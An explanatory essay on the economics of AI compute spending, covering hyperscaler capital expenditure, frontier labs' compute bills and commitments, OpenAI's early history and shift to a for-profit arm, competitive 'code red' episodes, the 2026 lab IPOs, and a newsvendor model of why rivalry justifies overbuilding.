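# How competition and product pressure drive spending on AI compute

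## What is AI compute, who pays for it, and how fast has the spending grown?

Compute is the capacity to do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to build and run a modern AI model. The word covers the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they use. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, spending on compute has grown large enough to show up in national accounts. According to Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, American businesses now spend the equivalent of 2.5% of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres, up from an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024.

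A popular explanation for these sums is that AI companies are racing one another, which leaves them little patience for slow research that won't lead to a product. That explanation is easier to judge once we know what the money buys, who pays and how much they spend. The amounts in particular are less certain than they appear in headlines.

### What compute does

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells most of them, though Google and Amazon design their own chips. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks the industry. Chips differ in speed between generations, so Epoch counts capacity in "H100-equivalents," the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

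The other common unit is the gigawatt, a measure of the electricity a data centre can draw. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

A company that develops AI models uses compute in several ways, including to train them. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers. In a training run, chips process a huge amount of text and practice tasks and adjust those numbers until the model performs well. The final training run produces the version that the company releases.

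Much of the work comes earlier, in experiments. Researchers think of a change to the model or the training method, write the code to try it, and need chips to find out whether it helps. Tadepalli points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and that compute is useful only if researchers have experiments worth running on it. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch sees the same pattern at other labs.

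Compute is also used for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users' requests. A final training run happens once per model, but inference continues for as long as people use the product, and its cost rises with usage. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training and the other half to inference.

### Three sums that people confuse

*Frontier labs* build the most capable models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *Hyperscalers* own very large data centres and use the capacity themselves or rent it out. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are the biggest. Some companies are both, since Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and Meta has its own lab. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave.

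This arrangement produces three quite different dollar figures, all of which turn up in the news as "AI spending":

- A hyperscaler's **capital expenditure** is what it pays in a given period for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Accountants then spread the cost over the life of the asset. Alphabet, for example, writes off servers over six years and data centres over anything from seven to forty.
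- A frontier lab's **compute bill** is what it pays in a year for the capacity it uses, mostly as rent.
- A **compute commitment** is a contract to buy or lease capacity in future years, and the lab often owes the money whether or not it uses the machines.

Suppose a cloud company builds a one-gigawatt data centre for $38 billion, and a lab agrees to rent all of it for six years at $10 billion a year. (The rent is invented but plausible.) The cloud company reports $38 billion of capital expenditure. The lab reports a $60 billion commitment when it signs, then a compute bill of $10 billion in each year of the lease. Adding up the first year's figures gives $108 billion, but they all describe one data centre, for which the lab will pay at most $60 billion.

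According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), SpaceX, which now owns the lab xAI, rented out its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic in 2026 for up to $15 billion a year. The same chips therefore appear first in SpaceX's capital expenditure and then in a competitor's compute bill. Outside lenders also finance compute. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout. Lenders provide the capital up front and expect the lab's future revenue to pay them back.

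Commitments are the largest of the three figures and the easiest to misread. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's commitments came to about $895.4 billion in the share-listing documents it amended on 2 November 2026. That is more than twenty times what the company currently spends on compute in a year. Hyperscalers also make commitments to their own suppliers. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchases on order at the end of September. Anthropic rents compute from Google, so some of Alphabet's orders are presumably for machines that Anthropic will use, and adding the two totals would count those machines twice.

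### What the hyperscalers spend

The four big hyperscalers reported their July to September results at the end of October 2026. The figures in the table come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except Microsoft's quarterly figure, which comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Guidance for 2026, as of January | Guidance for 2026, as of October |
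|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | over $140bn (an estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | about $210bn | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

The quarterly total was 84% higher than a year earlier, which implies roughly $114 billion for the third quarter of 2025. By similar arithmetic, the four spent about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and a little over $170 billion in the second.

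Annual totals are less certain. Fitzgerald notes that the latest quarter alone equals 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, so the 2024 total must have been about $250 billion. Epoch puts the growth of hyperscalers' capital expenditure at a fairly steady 70% a year, which implies about $425 billion in 2025 and roughly $150 billion in 2023. These estimates are accurate to the nearest few tens of billions at best, but they fit the other evidence. Another 70% increase from $425 billion would almost exactly match the companies' current guidance for 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that hyperscalers' capital expenditure quadrupled between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and early 2026.

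The companies have so far mostly described their 2027 spending without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports similar forecasts from analysts at Evercore and Bank of America. It also gives a total of $828 billion for 2026, which differs from the table because it includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX and uses the top of every company's range.

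Not all of this money buys AI chips. About $51 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion went to its cloud division, and the rest went to its other businesses, which include warehouses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that hyperscalers also spend on leases and power contracts for capacity that does not exist yet, and on maintaining older systems. But dollar figures understate the growth in computing power, because each new generation of chips does more work for the price. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

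In the first nine months of 2026, the hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure exceeded their cash from operations for the first time in data going back to 2011. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion in cash from operations, according to a Reuters analysis cited in Ghosts in the Machine's *Big Tech Spent $557BN. It Made $543BN* (2026). The same firms cut their share buybacks by 83%.

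### What the labs spend

The labs spend much less, but their spending is growing much faster. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a pace of just under $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. By the same estimates, Anthropic's spending has been quadrupling each year while OpenAI's has been tripling.

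OpenAI started from a higher base. Media reports put its spending on cloud compute at $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI in 2025, or roughly $6.5 billion to $7 billion. Much of its catching up has happened in 2026, when its spending was reportedly about $3 billion in the first quarter, on course for $6 billion in the second, and nearly $10 billion in the third.

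Some of that jump reflects higher prices. Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter costs included $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, and that such compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If that figure and the quarter's total compute spending count the same things, about half of the spending went to this more expensive capacity. Anthropic's computing power has therefore probably grown less than its spending over the same months.

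OpenAI's compute lead over Anthropic in 2025 was probably wider than their bills suggest. Both companies sell access to their models through cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch estimates that counting the Microsoft-hosted capacity might raise OpenAI's total compute for 2025 by about 25%.

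### How much of the world's compute the labs use

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the AI compute then in operation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30%. The Google and Meta labs added roughly another 15%, though Epoch was guessing at how the parent companies divide their chips.

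Epoch's more detailed estimates from September 2026 allow a check. They are in thousands of H100-equivalents for December 2025, with the range in which Epoch is 90% confident:

| Lab | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 |

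The central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the total depends on how many of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million were running and the labs had 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the labs had roughly half. CoreWeave said in 2025 that it had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks, which favours the lower share. But chip makers sometimes book a sale well before the cloud company takes delivery, which favours the higher one. The labs' share was probably less than half, but not by a wide margin.

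The rest of the compute goes to a mixed crowd. Smaller developers train and run models of their own, and other companies run "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and advertisements people see, take a large share at Meta. About half of the compute Google uses for AI goes to its cloud business, part of which serves outside customers. A story about rivalry among frontier labs therefore cannot explain the hyperscalers' whole $720–740 billion, at least not directly. OpenAI's planned budget and Anthropic's current annual rate together make about $90 billion, or one eighth of that. (The comparison is a loose one. A year's rent covers only part of the life of a machine, while capital expenditure counts the full price at purchase.)

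However, the labs' share of AI compute is rising. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Epoch calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI began with 20% of the total and kept up that difference in growth, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since it assumes that supply and financing keep pace. Still, the labs' motives are likely to matter more for total spending in 2028 than they did in 2025.

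### The claim about rivalry

The argument that competition drives this spending, and that research suffers for it, has three links:

1. Rivalry makes time valuable. In a race the reward depends on arriving before the others as well as on what a company achieves, so delay costs a lab more than it would cost a firm with the field to itself.
2. Labs buy compute to save time. With fewer chips they could get to many of the same results later, and they pay for more chips in order to get there sooner.
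3. The same haste crowds out exploratory research, that is, work on uncertain ideas with no product or release date attached.

None of these follows from the spending figures. A lab with no rivals would still need many chips to serve a billion users. And a lab in a desperate race might fund more exploratory work than it otherwise would, either because the race has led it to acquire a lot of compute or because it hopes an unusual idea will put it ahead.

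## When did AI research become a product race?

The belief that AI progress needs enormous amounts of compute is older than the race to release AI products. OpenAI's founders held it by the middle of 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT gave their rivals a product to compete with. In 2019, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, it gave up its purely nonprofit structure to pay for compute. Accounts of the spending often overlook this history and suggest that labs began to want vast numbers of chips because ChatGPT had set off a race.

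### A laboratory without a product

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Donors including Elon Musk and Amazon's cloud division had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years.

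The $1 billion figure was partly meant to impress. OpenAI (2024) writes in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that Greg Brockman and Sam Altman (now the chief executive) had planned to raise $100 million, and that Musk urged them to announce far more "to avoid sounding hopeless". The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

AI labs were rivals from the start, though they weren't competing for customers. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation drawn largely from the later court case between the two men. Google was the obvious company to worry about because it had its own research group, Google Brain, and had bought DeepMind, a London lab,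 in 2014.

Musk was already warning his colleagues in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of success rose every year. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months because he hoped a striking result would attract talented researchers, not because of sales.

At that point the founders didn't think compute was the main obstacle. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, replied that the field lacked key ideas, which come from top people. Massive clusters of computers were well worth having, he wrote, but "they play a less important role". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, along with later emails in which Sutskever gave compute a much larger role.

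### How the founders came to want so much compute

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a lab can use a cluster to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. Until recently a large cluster had helped only with running many experiments, so an academic lab could still compete with Google. Then engineers learned to split one experiment across hundreds of chips.

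Suppose an experiment would take one machine two years. Under the old methods, a lab with a hundred machines could run a hundred such experiments at once, but it would still wait two years for the results. If it can split one experiment across all hundred machines, it has an answer in about a week. Sutskever concluded that the cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

In a July memo, Sutskever argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He reasoned that researchers lose the thread if an experiment takes longer and simply use a bigger model if it takes less time, so the hardware a lab owns limits the discoveries it can make. He put Google Brain at around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI lab at 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy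 and $5–6 million to run over the next year.

These figures may be unreliable, because the 95% was a researcher's impression, the numbers for Google were an outsider's estimate, and the memo was a request for money addressed to the main donor. The memo predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 alone is five times that amount. Sutskever also did not think that compute was sufficient, since he listed several key ideas that were still missing.

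OpenAI also chose which emails to publish, to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. But the two sides agree about the costs. At the 2026 trial, Sutskever told the jury that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer", according to *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report on the website of the radio station AM 870 The Answer.

In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. The founders began negotiating to form a for-profit company, but the talks collapsed in September because Musk demanded majority ownership and initial control.

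Musk's warnings grew more drastic in January 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google" and proposed folding it into Tesla, his car company, with a budget of a billion dollars. Brockman agreed that OpenAI needed a major expansion. He also thought it should try its best to remain a nonprofit and refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Musk left the board in February. That December he told the others, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," and said that even several hundred million dollars would be too little.

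Musk was hardly a neutral judge by then, since he had said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. But OpenAI's position really was awkward, because the lab had been renting machines from Google, the company it most wanted to beat. Altman was negotiating that same month to move the lab's computing to Microsoft.

### A profit-making arm to pay for compute

In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the control of the original nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud compute, supercomputers and staff, and that it had decided to grow much faster than it first planned.

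The same announcement said that OpenAI was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". OpenAI hoped to create safe AGI first and then work out how to make a return. It was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a competitive race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

Competition with Google still mattered because it determined how much compute OpenAI needed. Many of OpenAI's corporate rivals belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses, so they did not have to pay market rates for computer time (Fortune, 2019). In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's Azure cloud (Bass, 2019, *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*). That autumn, Altman said OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised"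 (Fortune, 2019).

Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research, AM 870 The Answer reports from the trial. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at the company were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims at the time. He said OpenAI wanted Microsoft's help with very expensive projects such as giant data centres.

Compute may not have been the only motive. Brockman acknowledged at the trial that his stake in the profit-making arm might now be worth more than $20 billion, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026). The cost of compute explains why OpenAI needed outside investors, but not how much of the company its founders should own. The jury never ruled on whether the founders had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

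In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published better evidence for the value of compute than the history and intuition Sutskever had relied on in 2017. They found that a language model's prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, its training data and the compute they used. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the error by roughly the same percentage. With these findings, which became known as scaling laws, a lab could estimate in advance what a larger training run would achieve.

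In June 2020, fifteen months after disclaiming products, OpenAI began selling access to its models. Its founding disclaimer about financial return lasted longer on paper. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that a 2024 revision replaced the multi-sentence statement with a single sentence that doesn't mention financial return.

### ChatGPT and Google's alarm

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, so the underlying technology was not a sudden leap. The demand was surprising, with a million people signing up within five days.

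Google already knew that large models worked when ChatGPT was released. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT is based, and it had its own conversational model, LaMDA, which it had shown to the public only in limited tests. Google also had the chips, but it had not released a comparable product.

ChatGPT made that delay look risky. Goldman (2025) reports in Fortune that Google declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and people who get answers from a chatbot have less reason to search. In February 2023 Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, and the next day Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing.

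In April 2023 Google also merged Google Brain and DeepMind into a single unit, Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Pichai said the merger would speed up progress by putting Google's computing resources behind one team. He was probably at least partly right. In a 2017 memo, Sutskever had passed on a rumour that when Google Brain ran its neural networks, it used up the quotas of everyone at DeepMind. The two groups had overlapping aims and had been drawing on the same pool of chips, and Google had good reason to stop that when it was in a hurry.

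Labs had worked to deadlines before ChatGPT. Musk set one in 2016, and Sutskever wrote in a 2017 memo that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year. But those deadlines were for demonstrations that would win over donors and recruits. After ChatGPT, a lab that fell behind could also lose users and revenue, so the release date of a rival's next model became a commercial problem.

### OpenAI's own code red

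Three years later, OpenAI raised the alarm too. At the end of 2024 it had just raised $6.6 billion, and its main complaint was that it couldn't get enough compute to keep up with ChatGPT's rapid growth, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on industry benchmarks, according to PPC Land (2025). On 1 December Altman sent his staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to people familiar with the memo cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

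The memo's goal was a chatbot that was faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. OpenAI introduced daily calls and temporarily moved people between teams, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*. The company postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

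It is tempting to read this as a company abandoning research to chase profit, but several of the postponed projects were supposed to bring in money. Fortune reports that OpenAI had been counting on them to help it break even by 2030. The company put off income in order to defend its lead among users, and most of what it is known to have delayed was other products. (What became of longer-term research is a separate matter.)

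The changes in these reports also concern people rather than chips, as one would expect, since a company can reassign engineers within days but needs far longer to build a data centre. A lab that wants to respond to a rival with compute must either take it from other uses or have ordered it well before the rival's release.

The details come mostly from leaks, but OpenAI discussed its general aim publicly. A week after the memo, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said on stage that the company was trying to speed up improvement in a few areas of its models, and he promised a series of releases soon (Fortune, 2025).

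### The contest over coding

Besides Google, OpenAI had to compete with Anthropic, which had built its business around companies and programmers. Anthropic's main product was Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and edits software. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* (2026), an investor research report, estimates that before the 2026 surge in coding, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion and Anthropic's was $9 billion. OpenAI's had reached $25 billion in February, and Anthropic's had reached about $30 billion by the end of March.

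Sacra attributes much of the difference to how customers pay. Coding agents process a lot of text, and a customer's bill can grow with use, whereas most of ChatGPT's paying users have a fixed subscription. The comparison slightly favors Anthropic because OpenAI leaves out part of the sales that Microsoft makes on its behalf. With those included, Sacra puts OpenAI at about $35 billion, still ahead of Anthropic. By the third quarter the gap was harder to explain away, as Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI had $10 billion.

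OpenAI had already begun to respond. Its coding product, Codex, had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many by January 2026. In March Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees that Anthropic's success should be a "wake-up call" and that the company must not miss the moment because of "side quests", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Altman and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, were choosing which work to downgrade. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* (2026) called the new focus a notable switch for the company that had made ChatGPT a household name.

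This was the second such alarm in four months. Simo said, "We are very much acting as if it's a code red," and added that it made little sense to declare codes for everything, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*.

Anthropic was under competitive pressure too. Its revenue grew by "only" 45% between the second and third quarters, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. It also mentions claims of a seasonal dip in usage, so the models may not explain the whole slowdown. Still, if a few months of weaker models can cost a lab billions in sales, it will pay a good deal to have the next one ready sooner.

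### The race to list shares

In 2026 the labs also began to compete for money on the stock market. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised about $75 billion in June. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion that month. AP's *'We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it'* (2026) described the three companies as racing to their Wall Street debuts.

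OpenAI showed less urgency in its own announcement. *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) said that listing "may be a while" because some of OpenAI's plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. The order of filing is also unclear. Bloomberg treated OpenAI as the last of the three to file, but Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, puts OpenAI's confidential filing a few weeks before Anthropic's.

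Anthropic filed publicly for an IPO on 26 October. In November it sold shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, up 34%, but lost much of that gain the same day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash when it filed to go public. But Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the company's contracts require it to spend $70 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the next twelve months alone. At that rate, the cash would have lasted less than two years without revenue. Going public gave Anthropic a way to raise more without borrowing.

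Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that it matters which company lists first. Investors can now compare OpenAI with Anthropic, a listed competitor with higher revenue and much smaller losses, so they will probably demand a lower price for OpenAI's shares. OpenAI would then raise less money for compute, and Pejic thinks Anthropic and Google will lead the industry.

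The first part of this is plausible. The second depends on his claim that in frontier AI "cash often translates linearly to model quality", which the events of 2026 do not support very well. Anthropic spent less than half as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025 and overtook it in revenue the following year. OpenAI has not lost access to capital either. When Anthropic filed, OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027 and was reportedly raising another $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

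## How does the race argument justify such large sums?

Executives who order AI data centres argue that building too little is riskier than building too much. They seldom claim to know that customers will want all the capacity. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", according to NBC DFW, a Texas television station. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in the same week that there was a meaningful chance many companies were overbuilding, but he called their decisions rational.

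In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side", meaning building too slowly (Lazarus, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, 2025). If superintelligence (AI that outperforms human intelligence) turned out to be possible in three years and Meta had built on the assumption that it would take five, he said, Meta would be "out of position" on what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

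Anthropic makes a similar case in its October 2026 prospectus, though as a warning to investors. It says it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and competes for it with "some of the world's largest and most well-capitalized technology companies", as quoted in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to "close the loop", meaning that its AI systems build better AI systems. Companies list many possible risks in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weaker evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect than remarks they volunteer.

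The argument has four premises:

1. AI will be a decisive technology, worth more to the companies that lead in it than anything else they could build.
2. It may arrive soon, so capacity that a company orders later may come too late.
3. A company that arrives late loses much of the value.
4. Spare capacity has other uses or other buyers, so overbuilding wastes only part of the money.

Someone can accept all four and still think demand will probably disappoint. So Zuckerberg could say, in the same interview, that a collapse was "definitely a possibility" while Meta was committing at least $600 billion to American data centres and infrastructure through 2028.

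### The newsvendor rule

A company that orders data centres years ahead has much the same problem as a newsvendor, who has to order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The vendor loses a sale for each paper they are short and, for each one left over, the purchase price minus its scrap value.

Call the cost of being one unit short Cu (for "under") and the cost of having one unit spare Co (for "over"). Suppose the company has decided to build up to some level and is considering one more unit. If demand exceeds that level, the extra unit saves Cu. If it doesn't, the extra unit wastes Co. So the unit is worth building as long as

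(chance that demand exceeds the level) × Cu > (chance that it doesn't) × Co.

As capacity rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so the company should stop adding capacity when they are equal. At that level, the probability that demand will not exceed capacity is Cu/(Cu + Co).

If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, that probability is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and the company should build to the 75th percentile of its demand forecast. It keeps adding capacity until the chance of needing the next unit is one in four. If fear of rivals doubles the cost of a shortage, the probability rises to 6/(6 + 1), or about 86%, and the company keeps building until that chance is one in seven.

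The amount of extra capacity depends on the forecast. The table uses two invented forecasts, both with a median of 8 gigawatts. In the first, demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 12 gigawatts. The second has a long upper tail, because the company can't rule out an enormous increase in demand.

| Cost of a shortage, relative to a surplus | Build to | Even forecast | Long-tailed forecast |
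|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th percentile | 8 GW | 8 GW |
| 3 times | 75th percentile | 10 GW | 14 GW |
| 6 times | 86th percentile | 10.9 GW | 19 GW |

At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, doubling the cost of a shortage adds about $33 billion of construction in the first case and about $190 billion in the second. The race argument therefore justifies much more spending when nobody knows how large demand could become.

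A company still has to estimate Cu, the cost of building too little, and neither Pichai nor Zuckerberg said how many times larger it is than the cost of building too much. "Dramatically greater" might mean three times or thirty. At thirty, the company should build enough to meet the 97th percentile of possible demand, and any forecast of AI demand at that level is mostly guesswork.

The rule also suits some uses of compute better than others. Customers want a certain amount of inference whether or not a lab has the chips to supply it, but research compute has no such outside demand. A lab decides for itself how many experiments to run, and that number probably depends on how many it thinks its rivals are running.

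### Decisive for whom?

According to a Reuters report on its prospectus, Anthropic is betting that AI will transform the world economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did. Gruber (2026) discusses the report in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* and objects that this isn't enough to justify the share sale. He thinks the sale makes sense only if Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence, not if it is one of several peers.

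Gruber goes too far, since a few companies can share a very large market, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. But he is right that a technology can be decisive without being profitable for the particular companies that pay for it. Zuckerberg himself cited the railways and the dot-com boom as precedents. In both, companies took on too much debt, failed and left valuable assets behind. The railways transformed the economy, but shareholders still lost money.

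Some people at the labs would also consider a risk that sales forecasts leave out, that somebody less careful might build advanced AI first. Altman made roughly this case about Google in 2015. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' returns against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. A director who thinks Anthropic is the most responsible lab therefore has a reason to pay for speed apart from the money it will earn. But people at every lab can believe theirs is the most responsible, and they can't all be right. If they all act on that belief, each lab buys more compute without gaining on the others.

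### What does it cost to be late?

Zuckerberg's figures allow a rough estimate of when building fast makes financial sense for Meta. Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if it builds for superintelligence in three years and it doesn't come that soon, and loses some other sum if it builds for five years and superintelligence comes in three. If Meta thinks the early date has a 50% chance, building fast is worthwhile as long as being late would cost more than $200 billion. At 25%, being late must cost more than $600 billion, and at 10%, more than $1.8 trillion, which is more than Anthropic was worth when it went public.

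So Meta can justify the spending without thinking that early arrival is likely, as long as it thinks a two-year delay would be extraordinarily expensive. The record so far gives only limited support for that belief. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after a year of spending far less on compute, and Google started late with chatbots but recovered well enough to alarm OpenAI.

Customers help keep these gaps from becoming permanent. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A shortage therefore does more harm in the short run, since customers who can't get enough capacity from one lab can quickly try another, but a lab that falls behind can also win customers back with a better model.

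The main reason to expect a different outcome next time is that Anthropic hopes to use better models to speed up the research that produces still better ones. If that works, a lab might extend a six-month lead instead of losing it, and the others might never catch up. The claim that late arrivals lose most of the value depends heavily on this possibility, and earlier contests over chatbots and coding tools can't settle whether the claim is right.

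Anthropic's experience provides some direct evidence of what a smaller shortage costs. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, thought it quite likely that the company's revenue would pass OpenAI's in a year, according to Fortune (2026). It had done so by the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic relied heavily on costly short-term compute and made an operating loss of $567 million. This was expensive, but far less so than losing the most important technology in history would be. A lab that buys too little can often rent more at a premium, and in that case the premium is a better measure of Cu than the value of the whole business.

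Renting works only if somebody has machines to spare. In a severe shortage, the late lab may find none it can afford, and then it has to turn customers away or postpone its research.

### Who would buy the surplus?

Pichai argued in 2024 that even if Alphabet built too much, the infrastructure would be "widely useful for us". This is plausible for a company that can move chips between its AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers. Selling to outsiders can work too. Between May and October 2026, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini, even though SpaceX owns a competing lab.

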